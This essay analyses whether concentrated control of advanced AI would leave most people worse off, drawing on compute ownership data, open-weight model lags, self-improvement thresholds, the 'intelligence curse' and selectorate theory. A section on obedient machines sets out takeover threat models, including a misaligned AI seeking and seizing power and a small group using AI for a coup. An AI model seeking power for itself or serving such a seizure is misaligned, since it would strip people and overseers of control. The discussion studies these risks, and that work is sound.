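# Concentrated control of advanced AI and the argument that most people would lose by it

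## The argument and the terms it uses

Concentrated control of advanced AI means that a few people decide how to build and use the most capable AI systems, without effective checks by others. Some researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies argue that most people would lose by it even if the systems did exactly what their operators wanted, because those few would make the decisions and receive the income from the systems. Many who hold this view also distrust the obvious remedy of giving everyone equally powerful systems, because destructive misuse or runaway competition could leave most people no better off.

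Power is already unequal, but it is far from concentrated in this sense. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men have around $1 trillion. Yet over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. It is unclear how much of this dispersal would survive once machines did the work.

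### The premises

Step by step, the argument runs:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the work that people now do.
2. Control of that AI ends up either with a few people or with very many.
3. If a few hold it, most others lose their say in the decisions that shape their lives, and perhaps their income too.
4. If very many hold it, misuse or competition harms most people.
5. So most people lose either way, unless somebody finds an arrangement between the two.

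Premise 1 can assume different levels of AI capability. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do, at least as well as they do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The argument requires only AI that can replace enough workers for employers and governments to manage without most of them, which is less than either. The evidence on timing is poor. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, top AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do every human task by 2047, but the even-odds date for automating every occupation was 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions are nearly the same.

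Some versions of the argument add an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI systems. The first developer to reach this stage might get far ahead of its rivals, which would make concentration more likely. But the argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. If machines replace workers, the owners of machines gain relative to people who live on wages, even when ten companies compete.

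Premise 2 is the logically weak one, because control can lie anywhere between one person and everybody. The escape clause in the conclusion already allows for an arrangement in between, which a strict either/or would rule out. A fairer reading is that both extremes are bad and that the range between them is narrow or hard to stay within. How narrow that range is and how bad the extremes are remain separate questions.

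Premise 3 covers two ways people could lose their say. They could lose it suddenly through an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. They could also lose it slowly through gradual disempowerment, in which many separate decisions to rely on AI erode human influence over the economy, state and culture without anyone seizing power. Either could end in lock-in, where nobody inside or outside an arrangement of power can change it any longer.

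The loss of income depends on the labour share, the part of national income that is paid for work. The rest goes to owners of capital. The labour share also matters for politics, because a government that drew its revenue from AI companies would come to resemble a rentier state, which relies more on income from a resource such as oil than on taxing its people's work.

People could keep their income, however, and still lose their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a condition in which people may be alive and materially well off but have no meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and no realistic way to get it back.

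### Harris's two axes

Tristan Harris, a technologist who had earlier warned about social media, gave the plainest statement of the dilemma in a TED talk in Vancouver on 9 April 2025. In *The Narrow Path*, the edited text of the talk, he asks how society should distribute the power that AI brings, and draws two axes. On the horizontal axis, "Let It Rip", AI is decentralised, meaning that many can build or use it freely. Developers open-source their models and governments deregulate, so every sixteen-year-old can get the latest model and every developing country can have one trained on its own language and culture. On the vertical axis, "Lock It Down", AI is centralised, meaning that one or a few bodies keep its development or use to themselves. Governments regulate heavily and let only a few trusted players release AI, much as they do with defence companies or dangerous biology laboratories.

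Harris argues that "Let It Rip" probably leads to chaos, because the power comes without responsibility: deepfakes flood the information people rely on, fraud soars, hackers get into critical infrastructure more easily, and bad actors gain new capabilities in biology. "Lock It Down" probably leads to dystopia, in which wealth and power are concentrated in a few companies or in a state that watches everybody. He asks his audience whom they would trust with a million times more power than anyone else in society. He also accuses supporters of decentralised AI of ignoring the risk of chaos, and supporters of centralised AI of ignoring the risk of dystopia.

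Harris proposes a "narrow path" between chaos and dystopia, on which responsibility matches power at every level. The measures he names are modest, and include limits on manipulative AI companions for children, product liability for developers, campaigns against pervasive surveillance and protection for whistleblowers. None of them would determine who trains the strongest models or who owns the data centres, so the talk doesn't show that anyone could stay on the path. Harris takes encouragement from the nuclear test ban treaty, restraint over heritable gene editing and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, though he admits that AI is much harder. He calls both chaos and dystopia probable, but he bases this on scenarios and offers no estimates.

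His graph is better than his use of it, because a point can lie high on both axes. Whether the two axes are alternatives depends on what is being centralised. For example, millions of people could have free use of good models while a handful of companies kept the best ones, and that world might suffer some chaos and some dystopia, or with luck little of either.

### What can be centralised

Control of at least six things can be concentrated or widely shared. In the table, "compute" means the processing power, in chips and data centres, needed to train and run AI systems. A "frontier developer" is an organisation that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability so far.

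| | In few hands when | In many hands when |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One or two frontier developers make all the strongest models | Many firms, universities or states make comparable ones |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | The developer keeps them secret | The developer publishes them, which makes an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter |
| Access | Only staff or chosen customers may use the strongest version | Anyone may use it |
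| Compute | A few companies or states own most of the chips | Ownership is broad |
| Safety rules | One body decides what models may do | Each developer or user decides |
| Profits | They go to a few founders and investors | They reach savers, taxpayers or citizens at large |

Suppose that one firm trains the best model in the world, sells access to it cheaply to everyone, and belongs mostly to pension funds. Training is then completely centralised, while access and profits are very widely spread. A retired bus driver gets a little of her income from the model, and her grandson uses it for his homework. Neither has any say in what the model refuses to do, which customers the firm cuts off, or whether the firm keeps a stronger version for its own use. Fund managers cast the pension funds' votes. Control in this example is concentrated, even though the shareholder register and the number of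 users would suggest the opposite.

Weights can likewise be widely available while compute is concentrated. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that virtually all the major Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights. OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, and Anthropic had published no weights by August 2026. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to publish more. Nvidia makes the chips that such models run on, so free weights and concentrated compute would suit it well.

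Harris's "Lock It Down" treats access, safety rules and profits as changing together, but one can change without the others. A government could impose one set of safety rules on twenty competing developers and leave all twenty in business. Strict rules might drive out the smaller developers, but that is a separate claim about costs and needs its own evidence.

### Power to act and power over others

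Power can mean the ability to get things done, or the ability to make other people do what they do not want to do. The ability to get things done can grow for everybody at once. In NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates describes farmers in Asia and Africa who use AI tools to identify crop diseases and choose when to sell. These farmers have gained power without taking it from anyone else. Power over others is relative, so when one side gains it, another usually loses it.

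AI could turn the ability to get things done into power over others, because an AI workforce would remove the need to persuade people to do the work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, 80,000 Hours notes, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale now has to convince many people that it is good, or at least tolerable, and some of them may refuse. An AI workforce would not by itself put its owner in charge of a parliament or an army, and people who are powerful today will fight to keep their power. 80,000 Hours names seizures of power, sheer wealth and interference with what people can find out as the ways an owner could gain power over others, and reports that the experts it spoke to disagree about which matters most.

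The sociologist Michael Mann separates four sources of power. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from controlling production and exchange, military power from organised force, and political power from running the state. People can convert one kind into another to some degree, as when a rich man finances a candidate, but the four stay surprisingly independent. A police chief, for example, may have neither a fortune nor admirers. This independence protects everyone else, because a person who dominates one field tends to meet rivals who are strong in another. AI threatens it because the same systems could serve as workers, soldiers, propagandists and clerks, so a lead in AI might become a lead in all four fields. How far that goes depends on who commands the systems in each field. For example, an army remains a separate power if it buys its systems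 from several suppliers and controls them itself.

### Why the argument assumes obedient machines

An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what those who control it intend. The argument optimistically assumes alignment. Harris says that his axes assume AI is controllable, and that he does not believe it is. But if the systems disobey, the few who nominally control them hold little power either. Assuming alignment isolates the problems that would remain after engineers had made the systems obey. The assumption applies to both sides of the dilemma because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended.

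Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, brings out how near the two problems lie by setting their steps next to each other:

| Takeover by AI | Takeover by a small group with AI |
|---|---|
| People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

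A small group seizing power would need AI with the same skills that make a takeover by AI frightening, such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. Anyone who takes an AI takeover seriously because of those skills therefore has reason to take a human takeover seriously too. The overlap is much weaker evidence that the two are equally likely. A misaligned system has to get past its developers' tests, whereas a group of people has to want power, stay united and evade its colleagues, and the chances of each may not be similar. Successful alignment removes the danger of a takeover by AI, but it also supplies the obedient workforce that a human takeover requires, unless developers build systems that refuse such orders and nobody can undo the refusal.

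### Who holds the view, and who doubts it

80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on reducing this risk, but in 2026 some of the best-known men in the AI business voiced it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September that AI progress could go very badly if humans lost control of AI or if AI put enormous power in the hands of one person, company or country. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that the results "could be extremely dystopian" if one person or company used AI to press a worldview on everyone else. Altman wants a "narrow middle path" between rule by machines and rule by a few people, whereas Harris uses a similar phrase for a path between rule by a few people and a free-for-all. If one assumes that AI is aligned, the first of Altman's two dangers no longer applies.

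A month earlier, Altman had linked his two dangers. He told the podcaster David Senra that people frightened of losing control of AI may feel a need to protect the world, trade away "a lot of liberty for safety", and so bring about the rule of a few. Wheatley takes this as a dig at Dario Amodei, the head of the rival developer Anthropic, who favours stronger government regulation. Altman has an interest in making this argument, but the mechanism is real, and it is the step from chaos to "Lock It Down" in Harris's talk. According to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Altman prefers several AI efforts that compete and try different approaches. A handful of competing companies would satisfy that preference without giving most people any more say than they would have over a single company.

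In an August 2026 essay covered by Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), Gates wrote that AI would be either the "greatest equalizer ever invented" or the "worst source of injustice". In September he told NPR that control was among five areas of concern, saying that bad people might control the AIs, or nobody might. Hindustan Times' *‘History will be stunned’* reports an interview with The Economist in which he said that history would be stunned by the power of Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, and that governments must step in. That remedy moves control from companies to states, which is still "Lock It Down" on Harris's axes unless somebody checks the state. Gates had also told NPR that the federal government was "playing catch-up".

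The doubters object to different premises, and some don't address any. CTV News' *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* predicted resistance to Gates from many in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration, who blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad name. Their complaint is about tone rather than any of the premises. President Trump reportedly thinks AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president. That view does address the argument, but it relies on trusting one person, which premise 3 warns against. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects premise 4. Serious Insights' *Bill Gates and AI Turbulence* describes his hope for "personal superintelligence", in which everyone has capable agents of their own and benefits from them.

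80,000 Hours itself gives reasons why power might stay divided. More companies could reach the frontier if better results came to depend less on very expensive training and more on the computing done each time a model answers. An intelligence explosion might never start, or might end soon enough for those behind to catch up. Strong commercial competition would keep giving consumers smarter models. AI could also make direct democracy easier by gathering the preferences of large numbers of people.

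## What puts control of AI in few hands, and what spreads it

Training a frontier model costs a great deal, while serving each additional customer costs comparatively little. Economies of scale therefore favor large developers. If a model costs $2 billion to develop, a company with 200 million paying customers has to recover $10 from each, while a company with two million has to recover $1,000. The smaller company must charge more for the same product or find investors who will cover the loss.

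Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that developers also pay for a model before they know what it will earn, and soon have to pay again for its successor. Few universities can afford this. Marciniak quotes Stanford figures showing that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

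A rival that learns which of an AI developer's experiments worked can skip many of the others, so it can probably match the developer's model for much less than the developer paid. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while the other 90% went into experiments.

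### Who can pay for the next model

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, including $220 billion by Amazon. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that most of the third-quarter spending went on chips and data-centre construction. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, more than any of those four companies plans to invest in total in 2026.

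Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which a better model brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the compute produces a better model. Some of this is already visible in company accounts. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's third-quarter cloud revenue was up 103% from a year earlier, at $30.7 billion, and Amazon's was up 39%, at $46 billion. AI developers' own revenue has roughly tripled each year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors still provide most of the money these developers spend. For now, the loop therefore depends on investors' expectations of future revenue as well as on current revenue.

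Investors can interrupt this spending. The four big spenders lost about $900 billion in market value after they announced their third-quarter results. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon, which is the cash left after investment, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua. Alphabet, Google's parent, now plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion.

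Marciniak compares the boom with American telecommunications in the 1990s. That industry's capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom and many smaller companies failed, but their cables stayed useful. AI chips lose value much faster than cables. A crash might give newcomers cheap data centres for a year or two, but it would probably do more for companies that could survive on other profits until it ended.

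### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, roughly three quarters of it on chips that Google designs itself. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

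Economists often measure concentration by squaring each owner's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a single owner and 1,000 for ten equal ones. If Google has 25% and the other four have 11.5% each, the five contribute about 1,150. Smaller owners would add a little, so ownership is about as concentrated as it would be with eight or nine equal owners. That is far from a monopoly, although the measure doesn't show how hard it would be for a new owner to enter the market.

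Use of compute is spread differently from ownership, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats the two separately. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers together probably used less than half, though their share is likely to grow.

Several AI developers depend on companies that compete with them. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from the big cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, although both reportedly want to invest in their own compute. Google sells compute to outside developers while it trains its own Gemini models. Marciniak observes that a cloud company can be a developer's supplier, investor and competitor at once, and can reserve processors for itself. This matters more when processors are scarce, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports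 that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

Chip buying is also concentrated. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia can't easily offend these customers, so they have some protection that a university ordering a few hundred chips doesn't.

### Rivals a few weeks behind

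So far, expensive training has not kept any one developer in front for long. Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From then until June 2026, 17 more models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

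The count somewhat exaggerates the turnover because it tracks models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it, so the company led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and says several leads would lengthen moderately under a stricter rule.

First place also moves among very few companies. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, which is effectively a tie. In September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs a separate index, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. A customer who dislikes one of these developers can switch to another, but a customer who objects to something all three do has to accept a weaker model.

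### Cheaper models and open weights

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By one widely used estimate, the compute needed for any given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $900 million today would cost $100 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

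According to Epoch AI's data, for example, xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 10²⁵, a fiftieth as many, to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released nine months later. DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher on the index, 149.7 against 147.1, though the error ranges overlap and Epoch AI marks the Grok figure as speculative. By then the leading American models had reached 161.

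DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also an open-weight model. To measure how far such models trail the leading ones, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. The lag was six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the older leader. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

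The true lag may be longer, since open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Estimates for hacking skills also vary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10. All these estimates put the best freely available model less than a year behind the best one on sale. Publication is also permanent. AISI calls the resulting misuse risk irreversible, and a developer who changes its mind cannot take a published model away from its users.

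Downloading a model is free, but running it takes hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than forty consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most users will therefore have to rent space in a data centre, very possibly from a company that also sells a closed model. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

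Control also depends on how many copies of a model an organization can run. A charity and a cloud company may hold identical weights, but the charity can afford to run ten copies while the company runs a million. If AI becomes a substitute for workers, the company will have a far larger workforce. Open weights still help the charity a great deal in one respect, because nobody can cut off its access or change the model without its knowledge.

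Open weights also depend on developers that can afford to train strong models and choose to publish them. Alibaba, which has published many of its models, offered Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026 only through its own service. The model scored slightly above GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that another Chinese company, Z.ai, released a month later. If a few such companies decided that publishing no longer paid, open models would start to fall further behind closed ones.

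### What speed does to a lead

A rival that is four months behind has a larger gap to close when AI is advancing faster. A convenient measure of the gap is effective inputs to capability, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If these inputs grow *g*-fold a year, a rival *m* months behind has inputs smaller by a factor of *g*^(*m*/12). The growth rates below are illustrative, not forecasts.

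| Growth in inputs per year | Gap at one month behind | Gap at four months | Gap at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 12-fold | 1.2-fold | 2.3-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.5-fold | 4.6-fold | 14.7-fold |

The middle row is closest to recent experience. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, for combined growth of 12- to 15-fold a year. Data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so the current rate could be quite different.

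Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's data to convert gaps in compute into gaps in ability. They calculate that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever compute grows 2.7-fold. At that rate, a 1.6-fold gap in compute corresponds to about 3 points, roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. A 4.6-fold gap corresponds to about 10 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Most customers would hardly notice a 3-point gap, but a 10-point gap might decide a contest. Whether it would let a company overpower a state, or one country outgrow the rest, depends on many things besides model quality.

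Suppose that two developers are four months apart and both grow 4-fold a year. The leader then finds a way to grow 100-fold a year, and the follower finds it four months later. In those four months the gap widens from 1.6-fold to 4.6-fold. After that the gap stays constant. The follower is still four months behind, but that lead is now more valuable. The lead would also lengthen if the follower never found the faster method or lacked the chips to use it. If the leader ran into a limit, the follower would catch up.

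Public rankings can also miss part of a lead. Epoch AI notes that leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons. If the top-ranked developer uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that appears to be four months behind is seven months behind. At 100-fold growth a year, the gap is then almost 15-fold instead of 4.6-fold. The two delays cancel out if the rival holds its models back for just as long, but outsiders seldom know whether it does.

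A developer that keeps a model to itself gives up sales, which may be worthwhile if the model speeds up the developer's own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The figure is self-reported, and OpenAI did not give the starting level, so the final share could still be small. But OpenAI is short of chips, so the increase suggests that it finds this use valuable.

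### AI that speeds up AI research

A jump from 4-fold to 100-fold growth would probably require AI systems to do much of the research, as in an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. They study a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI alone speeds up further progress, without more researchers or training compute.

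AI that can do all the research does not guarantee this. If each discovery makes the next one sufficiently harder to find, progress slows down even when tireless machines are doing the searching. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, acceleration requires that

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. The response of capability to better algorithms, *c*, is the 6.5 from above. The unknown, *e*, is the amount by which one more point on the index raises research productivity. With these values, *e* has to exceed about 0.15, so each additional point would have to make research more than about 15% more productive.

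In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its staff reported that Claude models made them about four times as productive. The best Claude model had gained 16 index points since February 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is less than 15%, the rate at which the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

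This conclusion is shaky because both percentages are uncertain. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely too high. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers more widely and found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But the threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that rate in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed.

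The speed of progress doesn't show whether research has crossed such a threshold either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and points out that research can cross it before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid for other reasons, such as more spending on chips.

Developers' other figures are rising, but all of them are self-reported. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says that Claude made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. But producing more code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries, and in an influential 2025 experiment, AI made experienced programmers slower.

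Several things could slow the loop even if the models keep improving. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some improvements in algorithms only help in larger training runs. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. High-quality data may also run short. AI may become excellent at tasks whose answers can be checked quickly, such as making code run faster, but remain mediocre at choosing what to investigate.

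A shortage of compute would slow an intelligence explosion but would not spread control. A newcomer with brilliant AI researchers but few chips would have thousands of ideas and no way to test them, while the owners of large data centres could test theirs. The companies that own most of the chips today would therefore gain most from any acceleration that was still possible.

In August 2025, experts in a pilot study gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60% that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the earlier ones because a system could build its successor without speeding up progress.

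### Which layers are concentrated now

Five companies own most of the AI chips, and joining them would take tens of billions of dollars a year. The training of the strongest models is also concentrated, and even fewer people have access to unreleased models. Many people already have models that are six months to a year old, and falling costs will spread these further.

AI developers are still competing for the lead and for profits. Three of the four biggest spenders currently invest more cash than they bring in. A study cited by Cunningham and colleagues estimates that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than the companies earn from them, so a good deal of the benefit is reaching the public.

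In 2026, a handful of leading developers compete closely, a different but overlapping handful own the chips, and a much larger group uses slightly older models. Premise 2, that control of AI ends up with either a few people or very many, does not describe this situation well. Economies of scale could keep control with these developers and chip owners indefinitely, even without an intelligence explosion. But one developer would need an intelligence explosion, or something close to it, to leave all the others behind, because under ordinary progress the leading model has stayed at the top for about seven weeks.

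## Why governments and companies might need ordinary people less

Even very powerful owners of data centres and AI models might still have to treat people well, as long as they needed something from them. Employers need staff, who can leave for a rival. Governments need taxpayers, whose earnings depend on schools, roads and courts, and elected governments also need votes. If AI did the work, much of this need could disappear, and those in charge would have less reason to treat people well even if they were no crueller than before.

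In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that organisations which can use AI in place of people lose their incentive to invest in people. At present, they write, states and companies look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten a government's hold on power, by voting or revolt. When programmers were scarce, for example, Silicon Valley companies gave them high salaries, shares, free meals and laundry service.

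Some of this leverage works faster than the rest. A strike costs an employer money the same day, but a government that neglects its schools may not notice the lost tax revenue for ten or twenty years. People can vote only at elections, but they don't need a job to do so.

### How the curse would work

Drago and Laine start with large companies. Suppose a new AI system does a junior analyst's work faster and slightly better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. At first, most firms would stop hiring juniors rather than dismiss anyone, and promotions and resignations would gradually empty the bottom layer of the company. As the systems improved, managers would use a recession or a bad quarter as an opportunity to lay people off. The cuts would move up through middle management until only the top executives were left, directing AI systems. At a few firms, the board might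 eventually replace the executives too, though this is the most speculative part of Drago and Laine's account.

Competition drives this process, because a firm that kept its staff out of loyalty would have higher costs than its rivals. Unions, regulation, wary investors, and clients who pay for prestige or personal trust could slow it down. Manual jobs would last until robots improved. This prediction is based on incentives and could be wrong. If analysis became cheaper, companies might want much more of it, including the parts that still need people. But if the prediction is right, workers would lose bargaining power long before all of them were replaced, since a strike matters less when software can do the strikers' work.

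As wages shrank, governments would collect less tax on them and would turn to the companies that make or use AI for revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether governments come to depend on these companies the way resource-rich states depend on oil or mining. Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, Saudi Arabia's gets 75%, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo's gets about a third from mining. Such a shift would show that a government depended less on its workers, but not how it would treat them. Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo get nearly the same share of revenue from these resources, yet Norwegians are among the richest people in the world, while an estimated 73.5% of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a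 day in 2024.

A government that relied on AI revenue would earn little by educating people, so even if parents still wanted human teachers, it would have little financial reason to pay for schools. The same goes for public transport and support for people between jobs. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind rivals that didn't.

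Drago and Laine give financial return as only one of three reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries. The others are moral change since the Enlightenment and greater wealth, and AI would probably add to that wealth. In an economy ten times as large, a tenth of output would be enough to give everyone today's average income. Governments already pay for many things that bring in no revenue, and supporting people would take a smaller share of output as the economy grew. Drago and Laine accept that a rich, comfortable society is possible, but in their best case it resembles a more unequal Norway, where people without capital live well and can change very little.

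They also think that material incentives tend to win in the long run. One of their examples is the Bronze Age, when scarce bronze weapons let a small elite in chariots dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm large parts of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Changes like these took centuries, so they are a poor guide to how fast a modern democracy would respond to AI.

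No single company has reason to keep workers just to preserve demand, despite the common objection that companies need customers and so can't afford to impoverish everyone. A firm might have 10,000 employees who each cost it $50,000 a year and spend $50 a year on its products. If it replaces them all with AI at $10,000 each, it saves $400 million a year and loses at most $500,000 in sales. Its rivals can make the same calculation, and together they may destroy much of their own market.

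Businesses might then lobby for payments to the unemployed. Shops and food companies would have good reason to, especially if other industries paid most of the tax, and this could give people powerful allies for a while. But business as a whole would gain nothing. If companies pay $100 in tax so that people can spend $100 with them, they get their money back but have given away the goods. Drago and Laine expect more and more production to serve states and wealthy owners instead, for purposes that might include military security or colonising Mars. Companies would still sell one another land, energy and computing power. The need for customers therefore gives people some protection during the change but much less afterwards.

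### Whom a ruler has to please

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith and several colleagues developed selectorate theory, which helps to separate the value of people's work from the value of their votes. The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in power. To do so, they must satisfy a winning coalition, the people whose support they need. Its members come from the selectorate, everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. The coalition may be a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship or about half the voters in a democracy. Leaders can reward it with private goods, such as cash or contracts, which only supporters receive, or with public goods, such as clean water or free speech, which benefit everybody.

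A ruler with $100 million to spend in a country of a million people could hand it out in cash to the coalition or build clinics worth $300 to every resident. Clinics also keep people fit for work. If each resident earns $600 more as a result, and the tax rate is 20%, the government collects an extra $120 million, which the ruler can then hand out. If machines do most of the work, better health might raise earnings by only $50 per person, and the extra tax would be $10 million.

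| What the ruler does | Value to each supporter in a coalition of 1,000 | Value to each supporter in a coalition of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands out the cash | $100,000 | $200 |
| Builds clinics while people do the work | $120,300 | $540 |
| Builds clinics when machines do the work | $10,300 | $320 |

A ruler with 1,000 supporters builds the clinics only while people do the work. A ruler with 500,000 supporters builds them in either case.

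Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, express the government's budget as

*R* + *N* × *r* × *f*(*g*) ≥ *p* × *g* + *W* × *z*.

The left side is revenue. *R* is money that requires little work from citizens, such as oil income or foreign aid. *N* is the number of residents, *r* is the tax rate, and *f*(*g*) is what each resident produces when the government supplies *g* public goods. The right side is spending. Public goods cost *p* each, and each of the *W* coalition members receives *z* in private goods. In these terms, the intelligence curse is an increase in *R* and a weaker link between public goods and what residents produce.

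The right-hand column of the table supports an obvious objection to the curse, that people who lose their jobs keep their votes. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, and a party that proposed to abolish pensions would probably lose the next election. But pensioners have allies among younger people, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet had to support nearly everyone.

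Leaders also have a motive to rely on fewer supporters, because they can then spend less on public goods and have more money left over. In an economy that depends on educated workers, a leader who neglects most people loses tax revenue. AI could remove that penalty by replacing those workers. Votes would then protect people only if something else stopped leaders from rigging or cancelling elections. One safeguard today is that officials and soldiers can refuse to help, but AI might replace them as well.

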